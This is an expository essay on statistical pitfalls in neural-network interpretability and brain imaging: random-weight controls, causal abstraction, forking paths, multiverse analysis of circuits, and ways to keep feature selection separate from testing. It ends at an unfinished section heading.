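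The features show how this is possible. In the untrained version of the largest model, a feature in layer 12 was active on the word "trainers", both in a text about tennis clubs and in an advertisement for Asics shoes. In a fully randomised version, another feature was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Features like these are easy to describe and predict because they respond to one string of letters, whatever it means.

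Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random versions, the spread tended to be lower and did not grow with depth. Only the trained models clearly had features that were active on many different words and still easy to predict from their descriptions. The trained and random networks therefore differed in a way that the average interpretability score did not show. Heap and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features.

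Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found a clearer gap between trained and random networks. In a 2023 study by Anthropic, the scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers. In a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, do not correspond to a single input token, so a random network cannot score well just by keeping tokens distinct.

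In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they did the same with the encoder's weights. In a third, looser version, they let the decoder's directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

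The paper's main claim is that such baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by intervention. But the strictly random versions scored lower on editing. With a completely fixed decoder, one type of SAE scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a fully trained one. For another type, fixing the decoder reduced the explained variance (the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces) from 0.85 to 0.58. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

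The looser version came much closer, but it is a poor substitute for a model that has learned nothing. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, so it can move a long way towards a real feature. The encoder was also free to learn throughout.

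Probing with the single best feature gave similar scores for the trained version and even the strictly random ones. At one setting, a fixed random decoder scored 0.70, the same as full training. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will align with any concept by chance. Chance correlations in a small set of prompts disappear on new data, but a direction that happens to separate two kinds of text will keep separating them, so held-out prompts would not expose the problem.

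### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. To complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", an algorithm could store one variable, the order in which the names occur, and use it to choose the name that is not repeated. The researcher replaces the part of the activation that supposedly stores this variable with the same part from a sentence with the opposite order. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should switch from "Juana" to "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

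The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map that converts the activation into new coordinates. They swap the coordinates assigned to the variable and convert the result back. Most studies allow only linear maps, in effect rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter and colleagues asked what would happen without this restriction.

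They proved that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm perfectly. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, so that an activation identifies the input it came from. Each layer must also have, for every possible answer, some activation that leads to it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must give the right answers on the task. A sufficiently complex map can then act as a lookup table. For every possible swap, it looks up the answer the algorithm would give and supplies an activation that makes the network produce it.

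A lookup table may fail on new inputs, and the theorem does not establish whether such a map can be learned from limited data. The experiments therefore measure accuracy on held-out examples. For the sentences about two people, Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. They also fitted the algorithm, though less perfectly, to the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task.

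In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Using the most complex map, the researchers fitted this algorithm to a version of the network with random weights, with over 80% accuracy. Another algorithm copies the first vector and computes the answer from there. Its accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, even in the trained network. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small for that algorithm.

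In the model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. The most complex map was nearly perfect from the start, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training is therefore more informative than comparing the finished model with a random one, because it shows whether the explanation appears at the same time as the ability.

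The control thus counts against the complex maps and in favour of linear ones, but it does not show that networks store information linearly. The dilemma in the paper's title is that if a network stored the order of the names in a curved arrangement, a linear map would miss it, while a map complex enough to find it might also find it in a random network.

### Information passed along

One reply to all these results is that a random network, unlike the salmon's brain, contains information about its input. A probe or an SAE that finds this information will find it again on new text. Heap and colleagues themselves suggest that an SAE may be faithfully describing a simple computation that preserves the structure of the input.

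The mathematics is simple for a single layer without a non-linear step. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where z lists the strength of each feature and the columns of D are their directions. A layer with random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is the same list of features with new directions. An SAE that can find the features in x may also find them in Wx, so success there is a correct result about the input.

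This reply is sound for the claim that the activations contain certain information, but not for the claim that the network has learned a concept. The later version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts the reply and treats the trained network's improvement over the random one as the quantity of interest.

The reply may not account for all of the SAE results either. When Heap and colleagues passed structureless noise through a small random network with a non-linear step, its output was almost as easy to describe with a few active features as its output for structured input. Random networks may therefore create some of the apparent structure. The reply is even weaker for causal abstraction. A random Pythia model may well preserve the order of the names, but the trained map supplies the rule for turning that order into an answer.

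The reply also implies that failing the control does not prove a feature unimportant. In "The car is blue. The colour of the car is", a probe might detect "blue" equally well in a random and a trained network, because both preserve the word. Only the trained network answers "blue", and patching would reveal the difference. Trained networks occasionally do worse than random ones. The complex maps fitted the two smallest Pythia models less well after training than before, perhaps because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions.

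### What passing the control leaves open

Passing the random-weights test shows that a method's results depend on what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that this is a weak requirement. A program that scrambled a network's weights into a meaningless picture would pass the test for saliency maps, because new weights would give a new picture.

For a probe, beating random networks shows that training made a property easier to read, but not that the network uses it.

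This control can be almost too easy for circuits to pass. A network with random weights does not complete sentences about two people correctly, so a circuit has no such behaviour to reproduce there. A circuit that includes only one of two sufficient pathways would therefore pass, and so could a linear alignment map for one of several algorithms that fit equally well.

SAEs can also explain most of the variance in activations that have real structure while missing most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, most of them rare. They trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones.

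## Different defensible analyses of the same data

Every study involves dozens of small choices, such as how much to smooth a scan or which prompts to leave out, and several options are usually reasonable. If a researcher makes these choices after seeing the data, the test depends on the data, which can produce a false positive even without a search through thousands of voxels or features. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe this as a multiple comparisons problem that requires no deliberate fishing and can arise even when the hypothesis came before the data. Their reason, quoted in FORRT's glossary entry *Garden of forking paths*, is that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones.

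*Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices* (Gelman, 2018) gives the example of a researcher who notices a striking pattern among men but not among women, tests only the men, and later objects that there was only one comparison. Suppose that there is no real effect in either group and that the researcher would have tested whichever group looked more striking. The chance of a false positive is then 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, even though the researcher calculates only one p-value.

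Choices that depend on the data raise the false positive rate when they tend to favour a significant result, whether or not the researcher intends it. Rubin's page *the garden of forking paths* describes a researcher who drops a questionnaire item if it makes the scale less consistent in the current sample. This decision would vary from sample to sample, but, as with circular analysis, it is harmless if the item's consistency is independent of the final result under the null hypothesis.

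Choices also multiply. A researcher testing a feature for blue might read its activation at the last word or average it over the sentence, keep or drop short sentences, and use raw or rescaled activations. With k such two-way choices there are

2^k possible analyses

so seven choices give 128. If the analyses were independent and no effect existed, at least one would be significant at 0.05 in 99.9% of studies. But they use the same data and share most of their steps, so their results are correlated. If every pair of test statistics had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 83%, and with a correlation of 0.9 it would be about 23%. Correlation therefore removes much of the problem, but the error rate can still be several times the intended 5%. A Bonferroni correction is hard to apply here because the researcher never ran most of the analyses and may not know how many there were.

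### One dataset and 70 teams

Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, measured how much such choices matter by giving 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people. These people had accepted or rejected gambles with an equal chance of winning one sum or losing another. For half of them, the possible losses were half the size of the possible gains, and for the other half, gains and losses came from the same range.

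All but one of the teams had published fMRI research before. They had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses with their usual methods. For each hypothesis, they had to report whether they found a significant effect in the named region after correcting for multiple comparisons across the whole brain. No two teams analysed the data in the same way.

About six weeks after the teams submitted their answers, and before anyone published them, researchers could bet on the share of teams that had reported each effect. Team members traded in one market and outsiders in another. Each trader received tokens worth $50 and earned money for accurate bets, so the final price works as a collective forecast.

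| Predicted effect | Possible losses | Teams reporting it | Team members' forecast | Outsiders' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gains raise activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Half the gains | 37% | 81% | 73% |
| Same | Same range | 21% | 75% | 73% |
| Larger gains raise activity in the ventral striatum | Half the gains | 23% | 74% | 88% |
| Same | Same range | 33% | 79% | 88% |
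| Larger losses lower activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Half the gains | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| Same | Same range | 33% | 81% | 69% |
| Larger losses raise activity in the amygdala | Half the gains | 6% | 7% | 56% |
| Same | Same range | 6% | 27% | 58% |
| The amygdala responds more to losses in the second group than in the first | Both groups | 6% | 19% | 48% |

On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority. Two teams picked at random would give opposite answers to about 30% of the questions, compared with 50% if every team had chosen its answers by coin toss.

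The forecasts were too optimistic. On average, 28% of teams reported an effect, but the markets predicted 60% (team members) and 69% (outsiders). Team members still ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between forecast and outcome. They had an advantage because each knew one team's results and tended to bet in line with them. Nine hypotheses are too few to show much about how the two markets differ.

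### More agreement in the maps than in the answers

The teams also submitted their statistical maps before and after thresholding. The thresholded maps had little in common. For each pair of teams, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues measured the overlap among voxels that were active for at least one of the two. The median overlap was between 0.00 and 0.06, depending on the hypothesis. For gains in the first group, the number of active voxels ranged from 0 to 118,181 across teams.

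The maps before thresholding were much more alike. For each hypothesis, most of the maps or a large minority fell into one main cluster, with an average correlation between 0.44 and 0.85. For gains in the first group, the cluster contained 50 of the 64 usable maps and had an average correlation of 0.67, yet only 38% of the teams in it reported an effect in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. A threshold can turn a small difference between maps into opposite answers. With a cutoff of 3.1, for example, a team with a peak of 3.2 would report an effect and a team with a peak of 3.0 would not.

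Steps before the teams set thresholds and defined regions must also have contributed to their disagreement. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same lenient threshold and the same regions to every map, two random teams would still have disagreed about 27% of the time, by their figures. The strongest predictor of a positive answer was the smoothness of the map, which ranged from 2.5 to 21.3 mm and depended only partly on the smoothing the teams applied on purpose. The choice of software and the method of correcting for multiple tests also seemed to matter, but the evidence for both was inconsistent.

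When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the teams' maps in a meta-analysis, they found support for four hypotheses, including three for which only 21% to 33% of teams had reported an effect. This makes the study less discouraging, because much of the disagreement may come from teams missing a weak signal that their maps shared. But combining the maps only averages out the effects of the teams' choices. Any chance pattern in these 108 people remains, so the meta-analysis can't replace a replication with new data.

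*The Failure of Blobology*, an opinion piece, takes a pessimistic view and stresses how little the teams agreed. It notes that nine yes-or-no questions allow 512 patterns of answers, and puts the chance of coin tosses producing any one pattern at 0.0002, although 1/512 is about 0.002. But the teams agreed more than coin tosses would. If each team's answers were independent of one another, the observed rates imply that about 12% of teams would report only the effect that 84% found, compared with 0.2% for coin tosses.

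*fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* is a later study that used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen through the scalp. In it, 102 researchers submitted 38 analyses, and at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about one dataset. Agreement was generally higher for hypotheses with strong support in earlier research. Those effects may be easier to detect, but the researchers may also have adjusted their analyses until they got the expected answer.

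### Running every analysis

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend analysing complex data in several ways and reporting all the results. Steegen and colleagues had proposed a systematic version in 2016, called multiverse analysis. The researcher lists each choice and its defensible options, runs every combination, and reports how the results vary. Simonsohn and colleagues developed a related method, the specification curve, which plots the results in order of size and shows below each result the options that produced it. Readers can then see whether, for instance, every large effect came from the same metric.

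The researcher can't treat 128 analyses of one dataset as 128 independent pieces of evidence. To test whether the whole set shows an effect, the researcher can use a permutation test. This means repeating all 128 analyses after each shuffle of the labels and comparing the number of significant results with the number from the original labels.

### Early evidence from patching

In interpretability, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) was among the first papers to compare such choices systematically. It studied a form of patching that starts with a corrupted prompt and restores one component's activation to its value on the original prompt. Researchers can corrupt "The Eiffel Tower is in" by adding random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" or by replacing those words with "The Colosseum".

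When they added noise to prompts like this one, the effect of restoring layers peaked clearly around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, in line with an earlier claim that the model retrieves facts in its early to middle layers. When they replaced words instead, the peak was two to five times lower. The earlier study had also restored several adjacent layers at once, which produced a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects.

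Zhang and Nanda then looked for the heads of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". Noise and replacement gave different sets of heads on every metric they used. The choice of word to corrupt mattered at least as much. When they changed the second "John", they found at most one of the three main name mover heads. When they changed the first two names, they found all three with almost every method. Both results can be right, because changing different words traces different information.

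The choice of metric affected whether the analysis found heads that work against the correct answer. After the second "John" was replaced, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. The analysis therefore found only one of two such heads when it used probability, but found both when it used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

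Some of these options are better than others. In normal sentences, the name mover heads put 58% of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they put 26% and 21% on the two names, which suggests that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words and measuring the logit difference where possible, though they do not dismiss results obtained with noise.

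### Seven choices in the search for one circuit

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied multiverse analysis to the same task and model. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to document how high-risk systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second analyst with the same tools would write an incompatible one.

Mahale took every option from published work and fixed the plan before running the main analysis. Of the 15,840 combinations of options that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into one of nine short statements giving its main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

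Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. If all nine statements had been equally common, the figure would have been about 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41% of the circuits, and "late layers, sparse" for another 28%. Mahale also calculated how much disagreement would remain if everyone made the same choice at one step:

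| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Options in the grid | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces an ablated activation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective of the search | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

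The metric mattered most for the statements, but it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in circuit size, while the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt accounted for 79%. The choice most worth standardising therefore depends on the claim. The sample of prompts made almost no difference. Resampling prompts changes many individual connections, but a statement this coarse can stay the same when that happens. The grid included only two versions of the prompts for one task, so it is a weak test of the template effect that *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found.

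The 73.2% figure is hard to compare with the brain imaging result because nine possible answers leave more room for disagreement than two. Mahale's coarsest statement had only two possible versions, and disagreement on it was 39.5%, compared with about 30% for the 70 teams. This comparison is still rough because each team chose the analysis it trusted, while the grid weights every combination equally, including ones that few researchers would use.

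Much of the disagreement also came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections, so the searches found something real. But 27.5% understates the disagreement, because all circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement, and so did random sets that large. With those sizes excluded, disagreement was about 45% for the circuits and 70% for the random sets.

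The overlap between circuits has a similar problem. The median pair shared only 4% of its connections. But a circuit of 10 connections can overlap by at most 0.1% with one of 10,000, and such pairs made up about 18% of the total.

Bayat Makou and colleagues argued that circuits with different connections can do the same job. Mahale replies that these circuits did not do the same job, because they answered different prompts correctly. Overall, pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, hardly more than expected from their accuracy alone. This reply is weak for two reasons. The smallest circuits, which were also the most numerous, were right on only about 51% of prompts, so they explained the behaviour poorly. The most accurate circuits were right on about 95% of prompts and agreed on 92%, so they differed mainly in their rare errors. Mahale's study covers only one model and one task, and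 a replication on a second model was planned but had not yet been run.

### When two circuits count as the same

Researchers must still choose how to compare the circuits they extract. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with a sparse one, in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each model, they ranked the attention heads by how many circuit connections passed through them and kept the top ten.

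On proofs that both models got right, the overlap between their lists of heads depended on how ties were broken. Many heads had equal scores, and the program took these in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. The resulting overlap was 0.67, high enough to suggest that the models share much of their circuit. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores were the same. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from a random baseline.

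Other comparisons were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked three training methods by the size of the resulting circuits, as a share of all possible components. For each type of circuit, the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention heads. But for one type, it changed when they raised the loss allowed after ablation from 0.04 to 0.08. The ranking can also stay the same even if the circuits contain different components.

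They also ablated components of the sparse model that belonged to the circuits for combined proof steps but not to those for the single steps. Accuracy on the combined steps fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single steps stayed above 99%. This supports the claim that the components matter for combining steps, regardless of how much the circuits of different models overlap.

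The level at which researchers test a circuit can matter even more. If a circuit contains only the connection from head A to head B, a strict test keeps that connection and ablates everything else. Many studies instead keep every connection that leaves head A. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The looser test can make an incomplete circuit look faithful because it keeps many of the connections that the circuit lacks.

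### Counting poor analyses equally

A common objection to multiverse analysis is that it gives poor analyses the same weight as good ones. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reanalyses maps from 55 of the 70 teams, openly states the assumption that every analysis is correct. This assumption did not hold for all 70 teams. For the response to gains in the first group, seven teams had maps that ran opposite to those in the main cluster. Four of the seven had used models that failed to separate the response to gains from general activity during the task, so their results reflect an error more than a legitimate difference of opinion.

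The results also depend on which options the researcher lists. Suppose ten sound analyses find an effect and two versions of a flawed method do not. The effect then appears in 83% of analyses, but adding eight more versions of the flawed method would reduce this to 50%. In Mahale's grid, the rule for choosing circuit size discarded over 60% of the combinations for three of the four metrics and almost none for the fourth, which measures the damage from removing the circuit. That metric therefore supplied 52% of the final circuits instead of the planned 25%.

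Mahale calls the measured disagreement a lower bound because the software lacked some defensible methods, but adding methods that mostly gave the most common statement would reduce it. *CIRCUS* (2026) is more cautious about a similar measure, the share of settings in which a connection appears in the circuit. The paper uses this share to separate a stable core from connections that depend on the settings, and warns that the share would change with a different family of settings.

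Researchers can exclude poor methods regardless of whether they produce the desired result. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues suggest testing analyses on simulated data with a known answer, and researchers can similarly test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from programs, whose circuits are known. The evidence that noise disrupts the name mover heads is also a reason to exclude methods that add noise. However, a method that passes these tests may still fail on real data, so some disagreement about which analyses to include will remain.

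## Ways to keep selection and testing apart

To avoid circular analysis, researchers must ensure that the noise that helped select a voxel or feature does not also affect its test. To apply this principle, Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend that researchers analyse everything if they can. Otherwise, researchers should prove that the selection cannot bias the result or, if they can't, split the data.

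### The policy for brain scans

Analysing everything means testing every voxel, correcting for the number of tests and reporting the whole map. This uses all the data and involves no selection. But after correction the tests miss many weak effects, and the effect sizes at the peaks of the map are still inflated.

Researchers studying one region can also use all the data if they choose the region independently of the result. Viviani (2010) proves this for a common kind of study, in which researchers choose a region because a task activates it across participants, according to a one-sample t test, and then correlate its activity with a trait such as age. If the participants' data are independent and identically distributed, the selection does not bias the correlation. The average response weights all participants equally, whereas the correlation weights them by how far they are above or below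 the mean age. Those weights sum to zero, so chance variation in the average is unrelated to chance variation in the correlation.

If there is no such proof, the researchers select the region with one part of the data and test it with the other. They may explore the first part as much as they like, but if they adjust the region after looking at the second part, the second part is no longer independent.

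Splitting the data reduces statistical power. If a test on all the data has 80% power at a threshold of 0.05, the same test on half the data has about 51%. Kriegeskorte and colleagues reply that the first half provides a more specific hypothesis, about one region instead of 130,000 voxels. This only helps if the first half leads to the right region. For example, if a single voxel has a true effect that gives an average test statistic of 3.5 in the full data, its average in half the data is about 2.5. The highest of 130,000 independent noise voxels reaches about 4.4, so the researchers would usually pick the wrong voxel. For studies that lack power even with the best valid analysis, Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend collecting more data or accepting the null hypothesis. The second suggestion goes too far, because a null result from a low-powered test is little evidence that there is no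 effect.

They also recommend running the complete analysis, including the selection, on data that cannot contain the effect. A 2006 study had reported that single voxels in face-selective regions have stable preferences for different kinds of stimuli. Baker and colleagues applied the same analysis to voxels in the nasal cavity and found similar preferences. The original researchers soon admitted that some of their conclusions were wrong. Vul and Pashler recall in *Voodoo and circularity errors* (2012) that this case made them suspicious of the high correlations between brain activity and personality (quoted in Discover's *Voodoo Neuroscience Revisited*). Such a check can expose a circular analysis, but passing it does not prove that an analysis is sound.

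### Selecting again in every fold

Cross-validation recovers much of the power that a single split loses. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts (folds), uses four for selection and training and the fifth for testing, and rotates until each part has been the test data once. Selection must be redone in each round using only that round's training data. Otherwise the researcher repeats the error from the decoding experiment, in which choosing voxels with data from all the runs made random numbers look informative.

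The same rule applies to choosing settings. Suppose a researcher wants to choose the best of 160 combinations of layer and text position for a probe. In nested cross-validation, each of the five rounds splits its training data into five parts and uses them to choose a combination. It then trains a final probe with that combination and tests it on the outer fold. This takes 5 × 5 × 160 = 4,000 probes plus the five final ones, which is practical for logistic regression. The resulting accuracy describes the whole selection procedure rather than any single probe, since the five rounds may choose different layers.

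In 2010, Esterman and colleagues described a leave-one-subject-out method for defining regions in brain imaging. Researchers define the region using data from everyone except one participant, then average that participant's signal within it, and repeat this for each participant. *Context-dependent abstraction of temporal relationships during naturalistic episodic memory* did this for 17 people, which produced 17 slightly different regions. The method can also be used to choose when to measure. *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions* measured each of 31 participants at the time when the average response of the other 30 peaked.

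Researchers can check how much the choice of voxel depends on any one person by comparing the selections across rounds. In *The influence of reading ability on subsequent changes in verbal IQ*, all 33 rounds selected the same peak voxel. If the rounds had selected voxels in different parts of the brain, the average effect would have been hard to attribute to any one place.

Cross-validation does not remove every bias, because each participant helps to choose the regions for all the others. A simple example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a researcher predicts each person's anxiety score as the average of everyone else's:

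prediction = (total of all scores − own score) / (n − 1)

The higher a person's own score, the lower the prediction, so predictions and scores correlate at exactly −1 even though there was nothing to predict. Poldrack (2012) found in simulations that some bias can remain even when the folds are balanced to have matching distributions. A permutation test can correct for this if it repeats the entire cross-validation after each shuffle of the scores.

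### Selecting and testing with the same data

In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote that methods for modelling the effect of selection had "yet to be developed". Statisticians have since developed several.

Selective inference keeps all the data but calculates the p-value as if only results that passed the selection could have occurred. Suppose a score Z has a standard error of 1, and the researcher reports it only if it exceeds 2. The observed score is 2.5. Ignoring the selection, the one-sided p-value is 0.0062. But with no true effect, a score passes the cutoff only 2.28% of the time, so

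P(Z ≥ 2.5 given Z > 2) = 0.0062 / 0.0228 ≈ 0.27

and the result is not significant. The same reasoning reduces the estimated effect from 2.5 to about 1.4. The 95% confidence interval, which would have been 0.5 to 4.5, becomes −5.0 to 4.3. It extends so far down because even a strongly negative effect would, on the rare occasions when it passed, produce a score just above the cutoff. A score of 4 would still be convincing, with a p-value of 0.0014.

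When a researcher keeps the best of many features with independent errors, a selective test uses the runner-up's score as the cutoff, which can discard strong evidence. If the top two features score 6.1 and 6.0, both easily pass a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 tests, but the winner's selective p-value is about 0.54.

The method also requires a selection rule that someone can write down, such as "the feature with the highest correlation." It can't be applied if researchers chose the feature whose top passages looked most interesting, which may be closer to what happened. The simple formula assumes that scores are roughly normal with a known standard error, which is reasonable for averages over many independent prompts but not for a feature that was active five times.

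Data thinning, or data fission, splits each measurement instead of splitting the dataset. If a measurement X has normal noise with variance σ², the researcher draws an artificial noise value W with the same variance and forms

X₁ = X + W and X₂ = X − W

A researcher can split a measurement X, whose normal noise has variance σ², by simulating independent normal noise Z with mean zero and the same variance. The researcher selects with X₁ = X + Z and tests with X₂ = X − Z. Their covariance is σ² − σ² = 0, and for normal noise this makes them independent. Each has twice the original variance, so the researcher loses as much precision as by halving the data, but the method works even with a single measurement per voxel or neuron. It requires knowing σ. If the true value is 1 and the researcher assumes 0.8, the two parts correlate at 0.22 and some of the circularity returns.

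Thinning is poorly suited to network activations because they have no measurement noise. The same prompt gives the same number every time, so adding and subtracting W only produces two noisy copies of that number. The variation comes from the choice of prompts. A researcher could thin a feature's average score over many prompts, but splitting the prompts into two groups also keeps selection and testing apart, and it requires no assumption about σ.

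Another option is the flattened average. Bowman and colleagues average the trials from all conditions together, weighting each trial equally to remove the bias that arises when conditions have different numbers of trials. The researcher then compares the conditions where this average peaks, so the time window can adapt to the data. In two very similar experiments by the same team, one brain response peaked about 200 milliseconds later in the second than in the first, so a window fixed in advance from the first experiment would have missed the second peak. The researcher can preregister the rule for finding the window instead of the window itself.

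The method still needs equal noise, however. For conditions A and B and N trials in total,

cov(flattened average, A − B) = (σ_A² − σ_B²) / N

which is zero only if the trials are equally variable in both conditions. In certain settings, the method detected more real effects than the usual cluster test, but it can miss a difference that occurs away from the common peak.

Activations can easily violate these conditions. A feature might have the same average on blue and other prompts but vary much more on the blue ones. Activations are also far from normal, so a feature's average and its difference between conditions may depend on each other even if they are uncorrelated. A permutation test avoids both problems. If the researcher picks the 100 most active features without using the labels, shuffling the labels cannot change which features those are. The shuffled results therefore show what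 to expect from these features if their activations had nothing to do with blue. The researcher still has to correct for 100 tests, and this selection would miss a feature for blue that is rarely active.

### A protocol for one feature or head

Researchers can usually make new prompts, so most interpretability studies don't need these methods and can simply separate the search from the test. The following steps do this for a claim about a feature or an attention head.

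| Step | Feature for blue | Head that carries colour |
|---|---|---|
| Define the claim | Which texts it covers, and what else should not activate the feature | Which texts it covers, and how to measure the effect |
| Search on one set of prompts | Compare all 16,384 features | Patch every head |
| Freeze the choice | Feature, label, text position and cutoff | Head, its role, replacement activation and metric |
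| Test once on new prompts | Include other colours and things that are typically blue, such as the sky | Include new objects and sentence structures |
| Compare with random components | Features from the same layer that are active equally often | Other heads, patched in the same way |
| Correct | For the number of features tested | For the number of heads tested |
| Report an interval | For accuracy | For the average effect |

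The correction for multiple comparisons depends on how many candidates reach the test. A researcher who searches 16,384 features but settles on one before testing it on new prompts needs no correction for that test. A researcher who tests ten can use a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 (0.05/10) or the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Correcting for all 16,384 features is necessary only for claims that rest on the search itself.

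The comparison with random components shows whether the result is specific to the component the researcher chose. With 99 matched features, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100. Attention heads are harder to match, because a layer of GPT-2 small has only 12. Even if the chosen head has a larger effect than the other 11, the p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, so the researcher has to include other layers or report the head's rank.

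Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, followed similar steps to test a suspicion about automated scores. On Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of features, a language model reads an explanation and judges whether the marked words in a passage fit it. Chen noticed that passages usually had more marked words when the feature was inactive. A rule that counted the marks and ignored the explanation reached a balanced accuracy of 0.905 (guessing would give 0.5) on the features that had suggested it. Chen then froze the rule and preregistered a test on 500 other features, where it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of runs from another model, the comparison was inconclusive.

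Holding out features confirmed the flaw but could not have corrected the original scores, because the same program had marked all the passages. Chen removed the clue by giving both kinds of passage the same distribution of marks. Counting marks then did no better than chance, but a language model's accuracy hardly changed, so the model had probably not been using the clue. Chen also shuffled the explanations as a control. Another model's predictions of activations on new text had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true values when it was given the right explanation and 0.013 when it was given the wrong one.

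The protocol cannot rule out another explanation that makes the same predictions. For example, a head that provides one of two sufficient pathways would pass every step.

### Prompts from one template

New prompts are independent only if they do not share whatever could have produced a false result in the search. For example, an unrelated feature may respond only to a prompt's template. If the researcher splits the prompts at random, both halves contain the same templates, so a chance correlation in one half will reappear in the other. On new templates, the feature's expected correlation is zero. The researcher should therefore assign all the prompts from a template to either selection or testing. If the prompts come from existing texts, they should be split by document or source in the same way.

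Makin and Orban de Xivry call the general mistake "inflating the units of analysis". If a researcher measures ten people twice and treats the results as 20 independent observations, the correlation needed for significance falls from 0.63 to 0.44.

The error also makes intervals too narrow. If two prompts from the same template have effects that correlate at ρ, and each template has m prompts, then N prompts are worth only

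N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a researcher measures a head's effect on 500 prompts, 25 from each of 20 templates, and ρ is 0.3. The 500 prompts are worth about 61. If the average effect is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval is roughly 0.25 to 0.75, instead of the 0.41 to 0.59 that 500 independent prompts would give. Filling more words into the same templates hardly helps, because even an unlimited number of prompts would be worth only 67. Spreading the 500 prompts over 40 templates would make them worth about 112. To get an honest interval without estimating ρ, the researcher can resample whole templates with replacement.

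### Hiding data from the analyst

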